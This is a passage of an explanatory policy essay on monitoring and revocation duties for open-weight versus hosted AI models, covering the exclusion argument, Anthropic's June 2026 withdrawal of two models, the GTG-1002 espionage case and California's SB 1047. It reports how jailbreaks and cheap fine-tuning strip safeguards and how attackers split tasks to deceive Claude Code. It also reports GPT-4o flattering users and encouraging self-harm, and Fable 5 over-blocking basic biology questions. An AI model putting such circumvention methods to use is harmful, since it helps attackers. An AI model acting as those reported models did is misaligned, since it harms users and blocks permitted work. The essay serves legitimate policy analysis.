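# Whether monitoring and revocation requirements should apply to open-weight AI models

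## Hosted models, downloadable weights and the exclusion argument

A trained AI model, such as the kind behind a chatbot or an image generator, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and a big enough computer can run the model and alter it. Some developers (the people or organisations that train models and decide how to release them) offer hosted models, keeping the weights on servers they control and letting users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models by putting the weights online for anyone to download, whether or not they also publish the training data and code.

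Hosted and open-weight models are close in ability. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag of open-weight models behind the leading closed ones at less than a year, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) put it at six to twelve months. But the developer of a hosted model has much more control after release. It can carry out continuous monitoring, which means watching the model's use for signs of misuse or faults. It can also carry out revocation, which covers cutting off a user, terminating a licence and withdrawing the model altogether. A developer that has published weights can still terminate a licence on paper, but it cannot monitor or switch off copies that others hold.

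People disagree about whether the law should require monitoring and revocation powers for every model. Some argue that a uniform requirement would end open-weight development even if the law never mentioned it. Others argue that a dangerous model needs to meet the same safety standard however it is released. Both positions depend on how hosted and downloadable models work.

### One request, followed twice

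A user who asks for a program that scans a network for weak passwords might be a security engineer or an intruder.

With a hosted model, each request goes to the provider's server under a user's account. The provider can refuse the request if the account has reached its usage limit or been closed for an earlier offence. A misuse classifier, usually a smaller model that looks for signs of harmful intent, can block it next. If the request passes, the main model may still decline, since developers train models to refuse certain requests. A second classifier can check the answer before the user receives it. The provider can also log the exchange and use its logs to detect patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one account scanning forty networks in a night. It can then suspend the account. If the problem is in the model, the provider can patch it for all users at once or take it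 down. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, calls these "clear points of control", and one company holds them all. However, the provider can see a program the model writes but not what the user does with it.

Toby Shevlane named this arrangement "structured access" in 2022. He proposed that developers could let people use a system without handing it over, usually through a cloud service, and so block its dangerous uses without denying everyone access.

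To run a downloaded copy, the user first fetches the weights from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, which can see the download and refuse it. After that, the user needs nobody else to run the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run "quantized" models, whose weights have been rounded to fewer digits to take up less memory, on ordinary consumer hardware. The user's machine processes each request itself, so no internet connection is needed. Requests are logged or screened by a classifier only if the user sets that up. The only other safeguard is the model's trained tendency to decline requests. The user can remove it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, or can download a derivative, a version that somebody else has already altered. Only the person in charge of the machine can stop the program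 from running.

In a common middle case, a company other than the developer hosts the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a think-tank proposal, says that any company with servers can offer a public set of weights to its customers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. The host can log and filter requests and suspend customers, while the developer that trained the model sees nothing. A customer whom one host turns away can try another, or run the weights at home if the model is small enough. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open-weight model of January 2025, needs several servers in a data centre at full precision, although quantized versions run on high-end consumer machines. The use of an open-weight model can therefore be monitored in some cases, but not necessarily by its developer.

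### Which tools outlast publication

| Tool | Hosted model | Copy in someone else's hands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage logs | The provider can record requests and answers | The developer receives nothing; a company that runs the copy can keep its own logs |
| Misuse classifiers | The provider runs them on its server | The developer can publish them with the weights; whoever runs the copy can switch them off |
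| Account suspension | The provider cuts off the user | The user needs no account with the developer; a third-party host can suspend its own customers |
| Model updates | One change reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version; old copies work until their holders replace them |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | The developer can take down its download page; existing copies go on running and spreading |
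| Trained refusals | They work, though clever prompts sometimes defeat them | They travel with the weights; fine-tuning can remove them |
| Filtered training data | It limits what the model knows | It limits what the copy knows, and is the hardest of these to undo |

Casper and colleagues, from MIT, Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, explain most of the right-hand column. A user with the weights can easily disable safeguards outside the model, such as filters, a point that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also makes. Safeguards inside the model last a little longer. Researchers who design tamper-resistant training often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack such defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps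 of fine-tuning. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat even a defence that held for thousands of steps.

Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once copies have spread. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for which Casper and colleagues recorded over three million downloads a month.

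No developer can count the uses of its published weights, let alone sort the harmful from the harmless. This hampers both sides of the argument, because the missing records would be the best evidence of how much harm and how much good open weights do. As partial substitutes, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, suggest watching for abuse of comparable hosted systems and tracking altered versions that people share in public. Developers can also embed a fingerprint in the weights to identify descendants of a model, though Casper and colleagues report that ordinary modifications can make such marks undetectable. These methods give only indirect evidence of use and do not amount to monitoring it.

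What does survive is whatever the developer did before release. As Tse and colleagues put it, a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe removed material on biological threats at a cost of less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it threw out many harmless documents too. The resulting model could still answer dangerous questions when a user pasted in the relevant textbook passage. Few developers say much about such measures. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025: six mentioned filtering or curating data for safety, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing how its model behaved after hostile fine-tuning. (Silence in a report does not prove that the developer did nothing.)

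Hosting a model does not make it safe. Many providers let customers fine-tune hosted models through an interface, and Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way on ten hostile examples, for under $0.20, broke its safety training. The same attack worked on Meta's downloadable Llama-2. Once the attack was discovered, OpenAI could close that route for everyone, but Meta could not do so for copies already on other people's machines.

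### The exclusion argument

With these facts in hand, the argument against a uniform requirement runs as follows.

1. The law obliges every developer of a covered model to monitor its use after release, and to be able to end that use, for all copies.
2. A developer can monitor a copy, or end its use, only if the copy runs on a system that the developer controls or that sends it reports and accepts its commands.
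3. Publishing weights puts copies on systems that the developer does not control and that need not report to it.
4. No available technique gives the developer that control back while leaving the weights open.
5. So no developer can publish weights and comply with the law.

Therefore the law excludes open-weight release, although no clause in it bans such release. The usual term is de facto exclusion.

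A critic would do best to challenge the phrase "for all copies". If the duty covered only copies that the developer itself runs, the conclusion would no longer follow. Legislators may write the broad version without noticing. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, complains that policy proposals too often assume that a single company develops a product, controls its distribution and governs everything downstream.

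Casper and colleagues discuss three techniques that might restore some of the lost control, but a developer that used them to comply would no longer be publishing open weights, as the exclusion argument predicts. The developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own server, lock the model to certified hardware, or encrypt the model so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it. Existing encryption methods of this kind handle models with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion. Under all three techniques, as Casper and colleagues note, the user cannot run the full model independently, so the release is not open-weight in the usual sense.

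If the exclusion argument succeeds, it establishes that the requirements would in effect exclude open-weight models. Showing that this is bad takes a further premise, that open-weight release is worth keeping, and that premise has decent support. Sokhansanj points to hospitals that use local models to anonymise radiology reports, and to lawyers who risk breaching a client's confidence if a cloud provider records their prompts. Tse and colleagues observe that some safety research needs direct access to the weights. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI models run on, so for much of the world a downloaded model is the main alternative to sending data abroad. These benefits may not outweigh the risk of a particular model, but a legislature should weigh them rather than exclude open weights by accident.

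### Impossible, too costly, or too uncertain

People who warn of exclusion often have different complaints in mind, and evidence for one does little for the others.

The argument above is that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies of a model that other people have downloaded. If this is correct, it applies to Google as much as to a graduate student, because no amount of money can restore control over a file on someone else's computer. Exempting small companies would therefore not solve the problem, but limiting the duty to copies the developer controls would. The argument does not extend to testing a model, documenting it or filtering its training data, all of which a developer can do before publishing anything.

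A different complaint is that compliance is possible but too expensive for small developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture in the scrutiny of open models, in which safety rules entrench the largest firms by making it harder for competitors to release models. The strength of this complaint depends on the duty. The filtering method described above cost little compared with the training run. Thorough testing against hostile fine-tuning is more expensive, since an attacker can vary the data, the learning rate and much else, and Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. The complaint needs to be supported with cost figures for a specific duty and a specific size of developer. If the figures show that developers of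 that size cannot afford the duty, it can be kept with a threshold, an exemption or a subsidy.

A developer that can meet a duty and pay for it may still hold back a model because it cannot tell what the duty covers. The obvious worry is that a stranger will fine-tune the model, strip out its refusals and cause harm with the result. Tse and colleagues say it is not yet settled who is responsible in that case. The claim that this uncertainty deters releases needs an example of a developer that shelved a release for this reason, and their framework does not give one. If legal doubt does deter releases, clearer drafting would help, as would the safe harbours from liability that Sokhansanj proposes.

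### The equal-standard reply

Two developers might have models equally able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. One hosts its model, and the law requires it to run classifiers, keep logs and cut off anyone who tries to get this help. The other publishes its weights. If the law excuses the second developer because it has no logs or accounts, that developer escapes the duty by giving up the means of performing it, and the riskier release faces fewer requirements. When a dangerous capability needs a safeguard, a developer's choice to give the safeguard up is no reason to waive it. On this view, rules that keep such an open-weight model off the market are working as intended, and they would also exclude a hosted model whose classifiers did not work.

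Some developers that publish open weights support the principle, as do some that do not. Tse and colleagues, including Z.AI, argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because so little can restrain it after release. They recommend a staged or restricted release where risks are tolerable only with safeguards, and no release where a model crosses a red line until the developer has re-evaluated it. Z.AI staged the release of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through its own interface, and it released the weights only after the evaluations were complete. Anthropic, which has published no open weights, took a related position in July 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, both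 open and closed, but did not ask for monitoring or revocation afterwards. The journalist Masnick (2026) nonetheless charged in the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

The reply applies only to models with a dangerous capability, and most of the disagreement is about that condition. Amodei himself describes open-weight models without such a capability as a public good, so the reply does not support a monitoring duty that covers every model. It also assumes that withholding the weights would remove a danger. If existing models, search engines and other tools already offer the same help, then the marginal risk, meaning the risk that this release adds, is small, and so is the benefit of withholding the weights. But Tse and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding a little risk,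 can add up to a lot.

The principle also requires both developers to reduce the danger to the same level, but it does not require both to use logs and account suspension. If a developer could show that filtered training data left its model unable to help with a virus, even after hostile fine-tuning and with access to a textbook, it would meet the standard without monitoring. Present methods seem to fall short of that for the most capable models, which is a good reason to withhold some of them but a poor reason to legally require one set of tools for all of them. The standard applies to hosted models as well. Signatories of a July 2026 industry letter object that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

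Gomes raises the practical concern that restriction without a supervised alternative would push people towards channels nobody can audit. His evidence is suggestive at best. It includes the smuggling of restricted chips and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither example involves people turning to unsupervised copies because a law kept weights off the market.

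### Duties that follow knowledge and control

The alternative to a uniform requirement is to make each actor responsible for what it can observe and change. Slater writes that obligations "should reflect an actor's actual knowledge and control". His example is a 2025 California law that required operating system providers to collect each user's age at account setup, which suits Apple or Microsoft but makes little sense for a volunteer project that has no accounts. Legislators then revised the law's text to exclude those who distribute software under licences that let anyone copy, redistribute and modify it, which left the duty with companies that could carry it out.

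In a rough version of this division for AI models, the developer would be responsible for the training data, the tests, the documentation and the decision to publish. A hosting platform would be responsible for what it lists, and can delete the listing. A deployer, which uses the model in a product or service, has the logs and customer accounts, so it would handle monitoring and suspension. Users would be responsible for what they do, and independent researchers can examine the weights for faults the developer missed. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining points of control once the weights are public. Gomes assesses hardware, software, institutions and liability against five kinds of threat and finds that none of them deals with all five.

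Placing duties on whoever has knowledge and control of a model works poorly for private copies. When someone runs an altered model offline, only the person doing the harm has that knowledge and control, and a duty on that person is about as effective as any other law against the harm itself. That may be acceptable for most models, as it is for most software, but not for a model that could help start an epidemic. The argument for holding open-weight and hosted models to the same standard is strongest in that case, because once the weights are published, nobody else can control how a private copy is used.

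A monitoring or revocation rule therefore cannot be assessed without knowing whom it binds, what it requires them to do, and which copies it covers. For example, a rule might require developers to suspend abusive accounts. A publisher of open weights can comply as easily as any other developer if the rule covers only copies that developers run on their own servers, but it cannot comply if the rule covers every copy.

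## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic switched off two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after launching them. It could do this because the models ran only on its own servers and those of its cloud partners. Anthropic was complying with a government order about foreign users, but it cut off every customer, including those who had not misused the models.

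### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had warned since April that its Mythos models were too good at finding software security flaws to be released widely. It shared them through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that redirected many requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

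Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter immediately required Anthropic to have a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

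The government and Anthropic described the danger differently. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since a foreign agency could use a jailbroken model to look for targets. But Lutnick did not explain which intelligence uses he meant.

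The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably tell in real time which of its users were foreign nationals. For this purpose, the term means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as companies incorporated abroad. An internet address suggests a user's location but not their citizenship, and one business account may serve employees from a dozen countries. The order took effect at once, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, so Anthropic turned both models off for everyone and left its other models running. Cutting off only foreign users would have required checking every user's identity in advance, which is itself a burden.

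Commerce may not have had the power to issue the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a prompt into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that such access is not an export. Handing over the weights probably would be a release, but the rules exempt software already in wide circulation, which would seem to cover weights that anyone may download. If so, this legal power is poorly suited to hosted models and may not apply to published ones at all.

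### The return of the models

Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts over 100 American companies and federal agencies among them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the permission covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so Anthropic could serve those organisations without checking their employees' nationality.

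Restoring access to Fable 5 took longer. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the Center agreed both were extraordinarily strong. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The public regained access on 1 July, nearly three weeks after losing it.

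The order looks out of proportion to the weakness that prompted it. Anthropic ran the same tests on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 belongs to a Chinese family of open-weight models, so the US government could not have withdrawn it by letter. The government also did not consult widely before acting. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required. However, Anthropic made the comparison with other models itself, and the company badly wanted its product back. Officials may also have feared that a narrow jailbreak would soon lead to a broader one.

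Supporters of a withdrawal power can also cite the episode to argue that, if testing before release cannot find every fault, it is useful to be able to act afterwards. Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Outsiders still found a gap in the safeguards that needed closing.

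But the eventual remedy was a patch, which a hosted provider can apply while a model stays in service. Officials could not have known on 12 June how long the patch would take, so a short suspension might have been defensible if the hazard had been grave. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants this done through a statutory process with clear technical grounds. It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure.

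### The cost to customers

Because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, few businesses can have built much on it. A company that had spent two years building its products around a model would have lost far more. Cyber defenders were worse off than the businesses using Fable 5, because they lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the removal hurt some allied countries' cyber capabilities. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, users complained within days of the model's return that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

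The shutdown also made customers warier of depending on one provider. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, argues that it forced potential customers to recognise that relying on American hosted models for anything essential might be unwise, and that they needed at least a fall-back. He found this view most common in Europe, but many more American companies were also talking about open models. The most capable open models were Chinese, which brought reputational risks and the possibility that Washington would cut off access to them too. This partly supports Gomes's worry that restrictions push people towards models nobody can supervise, although Kahn reports what companies were discussing, and they may not have switched.

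A government with a grievance against a provider can also take advantage of the ability to shut down its models centrally. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. There is no proof that this dispute influenced the June order, but a customer deciding whether to depend on a hosted model has to consider the provider's political relations as well as its technology.

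Monitoring also reduced some customers' privacy, even when their access was never in danger. Some businesses with strict privacy obligations buy AI services under "zero data retention", which means the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this for Mythos-class models from 9 June. The company would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform, but consumer plans would not change. Customers who needed zero retention could still use older Claude models. Anthropic admitted that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers" but argued that it needed the records to study and stop jailbreaks.

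The data retention rule lasted less than three months in that form. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the reversal to pressure from business customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company announced a replacement on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and plans to release it in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention.

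Anthropic has therefore temporarily suspended a safeguard for those customers that it had called necessary. Supporters of a legal monitoring duty could reasonably take this as evidence that companies relax monitoring under commercial pressure. Critics could answer that a law written in June might have made the 30-day rule mandatory and prevented Anthropic from finding a less intrusive one. A duty that specifies what a provider must be able to detect, but not who stores the data, would partly address both concerns.

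### Monitoring that led to action: GTG-1002

Amazon's researchers, not Anthropic's usage records, revealed the weakness in Fable 5. Anthropic's best-documented case of monitoring that led to action is an espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002.

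The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion.

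Screening individual requests had failed to stop the attack. Anthropic writes in its full report that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By the time of the bans, a small number of intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic later improved its classifiers and began work on earlier detection. It does not say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long the attackers went unnoticed before the ten-day investigation.

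If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, the targets could still have noticed the intrusions through their own defences, since the attackers relied mostly on standard hacking tools. But nobody could have linked the thirty attacks by looking at how the model was used.

This is all the company's own account, and outsiders have little means of checking it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of attacking computers, that help others recognise the same intruder. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders cannot work out without them whether the campaign reached them too. The case is decent evidence that a provider can spot abuse and close accounts, but weak evidence of how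 often it does so or how much harm it prevents. Providers can also be slow to understand what is happening on their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI took days to trace an attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

### What a withdrawal power is worth

A rough formula helps to compare these benefits and costs:

value of a withdrawal power = p × H × s

Here p is the chance that someone finds a serious hazard after release, and H is the harm still to come after that if nobody withdraws the model. H should leave out harm that attackers could do just as easily with other tools, and it shrinks the longer detection takes. s is the share of harmful use that withdrawal would stop.

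One must then subtract the expected loss from wrongful withdrawal, which is the chance that someone withdraws a model without good reason multiplied by the resulting loss to its users. The table gives an example in which all the figures are invented. Both models have the same hazard, to isolate the effect of publishing the weights.

| Invented figures | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
| --- | --- | --- |
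| Chance of finding a serious hazard (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Harm still to come (H) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Share of harmful use reached (s) | 90% | 10% |
| Value before costs (p × H × s) | $90 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a wrongful withdrawal | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of one wrongful withdrawal | $300 million | $30 million |
| Expected cost of wrongful withdrawal | $30 million | $3 million |
| Net value | $60 million | $7 million |

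Withdrawing an open-weight model after people have downloaded it still has a small effect, because hosting platforms can delete the file and companies that serve the model to customers may agree to stop. A wrongful withdrawal also does less damage than it would with a closed model, since innocent users keep their copies, as attackers do.

In this example, officials are twice as likely to withdraw a hosted model wrongly as rightly, but the power is still worth having because a real hazard does much more harm than a mistaken withdrawal. If the chance of a wrongful withdrawal rose from 10% to 30%, the power's net value would fall to zero. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the June order was a mistake, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere and H was close to zero.

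Narrower measures can do better than withdrawing a whole model. Suppose that closing individual accounts, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, reaches only 60% of harmful use, but that a mistake costs $1 million because it affects only a few customers. With the other figures unchanged, the net value is $59.9 million, almost the same as for withdrawing the model. A law that requires "revocation" without specifying which kind might impose a large risk on innocent users for very little extra safety.

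The $53 million difference between the two columns is the value of the protection that society loses when the developer publishes the weights instead of hosting the model. A law that requires developers to be able to withdraw a model keeps that protection only by preventing the release, so society also loses the benefits of the release. For this model, the law is worthwhile only if those benefits are worth less than $53 million.

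The result depends heavily on H, the harm that misuse could cause. If H is $2 trillion, as it might be in a pandemic, the gap grows to about $80 billion, and it is hard to think of benefits from a single release that would outweigh it. If H is only $20 million, the power to withdraw even the hosted model is worth $900,000 before costs, far less than the $30 million that wrongful withdrawals are expected to cost its users.

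## California's SB 1047 and its shutdown requirement

In 2024 California nearly required the developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February. The version history of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendments before both houses passed the bill at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

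Opponents argued that the shutdown requirement would in effect ban open-weight models. That was a reasonable worry about the bill as introduced, but the final text limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled. A narrower dispute remained over how careful a developer must be before publishing weights.

### Which models the bill covered

Wiener aimed the bill at models more capable than any on the market. As he introduced it on 7 February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), as well as models likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The benchmark test could have caught small developers, since better training methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance over time. By early June the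 California Legislature had dropped that test and required that the computing power also cost more than $100 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power in the threshold.

Under the final text, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Anyone who fell short of either threshold had no duties as a developer, but the original developer had duties concerning "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but not the dollar thresholds.

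### Four definitions of "full shutdown"

Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". The definition of that term changed several times.

| Text | What the shutdown had to stop | Did it reach a stranger's downloaded copy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As introduced, 7 February | The model, all copies and all derivatives on devices in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" | Arguably |
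| As amended, 5 June | The same, but only on devices held by the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster, with an exception for standard licences | No |
| Committee proposal, 18 June | Training, the covered model, and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | No, since a downloaded copy counted as a derivative |
| Final text, August | Training, and any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer" | No |

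The 5 June exception covered models obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. An open-weight licence usually fits that description, because it offers everyone the same terms. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* links the change to fears among supporters of open models that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement. The California Chamber of Commerce still found the exception hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

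The committee responded by rewriting the definition. It explained in its analysis that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, rather than putting an "immutable kill switch" in the model people download.

### Was the early text a ban?

Wiener maintained that the shutdown requirement had never applied to published weights. On 20 May, before the amendments, he wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) that developers had to be able to shut down a model only while it remained in their possession. In July the investment firms Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz were still warning of a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener called this false in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) and said that the recent amendment had made his original intention "crystal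 clear".

The February text did not state that intention. It referred to devices in the possession of "a person", defined as any individual, company or other non-governmental group. On the natural reading, a developer had to be able to stop every copy on anyone's machine. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill did not explain how this could work once a third party had downloaded a model.

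There is a decent legal argument for Wiener's reading. Every computer is in some person's possession, so if "a person" meant anybody, the phrase would have excluded almost nothing. Courts generally try to avoid interpretations that make words in a statute redundant, so they might have taken "a person" to mean the person carrying out the shutdown. But a company deciding whether to publish a model that had cost it $100 million would have been unwise to rely on courts reading it that way.

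Even on the harsher reading, the early text did not exclude every open-weight model. Most models fell below the threshold. For the rest, the shutdown duty ended if the developer could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or was close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to allow for what others might do to the model after release. The AI Alliance thought this exemption impracticable, and it would have been hard to obtain for a powerful model that anyone could fine-tune.

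The Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, arguing that a developer could not test a model without training it, and could not train it without first certifying that it was safe. But a developer could train an uncertified model under the bill's safeguards, then test it and certify it.

On a harsh reading, the early bill would have prevented the open release of very capable models whose developers could not rule out serious danger. That is much narrower than a ban on open-weight models, and it would have blocked roughly the models that supporters of an equal safety standard would want blocked. But the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) reasonably described the effect as a gradual phasing out of open-source AI "near today's frontier". If the threshold had stayed fixed while ordinary models grew past it, more and more of them would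 have needed a determination.

### Was the final text a ban?

The final shutdown clause did not exclude open-weight models. A developer had to be able to stop only its own training runs and the copies on systems it controlled. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. An unsigned guide favourable to the bill, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, states this outright. The first premise of the exclusion argument, which concerns a shutdown requirement for all copies, therefore no longer described the bill, because the legislature had narrowed the requirement.

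Wiener described the provision as "more friendly to open source developers than closed source developers". He meant this as reassurance, but supporters of an equal safety standard complain about the same difference, since the shutdown requirement did not apply to copies a developer gave away.

The final bill placed a separate shutdown duty on companies that operated large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down the resources that customer was using to train or run models. If a business ran a downloaded model at that scale on rented machines, its cloud provider could have stopped it even though the developer could not. Neither could have stopped a copy running on someone's own hardware.

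The bill did not require developers to monitor users. Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them, but they had no duty to report incidents they never learned of. For copies of a model held by other people, the main protection was a set of duties that developers had to meet before release.

### Duties of care for derivatives

The final text of SB 1047 required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent its model and the model's derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or criminal conduct by an AI model; or a comparably grave harm. The developer also had to test for dangers that might appear after fine-tuning, and could not release the model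 if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. All of these duties extended to copies outside the developer's control.

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model and then publishes the weights. A stranger fine-tunes away the model's refusals for $5,000 and uses it to plan an attack on a power grid that does $600 million of damage. Under SB 1047, the developer would have no duty to shut down the stranger's copy, but the attorney general could still sue over what the developer did before publication.

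The case would depend on what the developer knew or should have found out:

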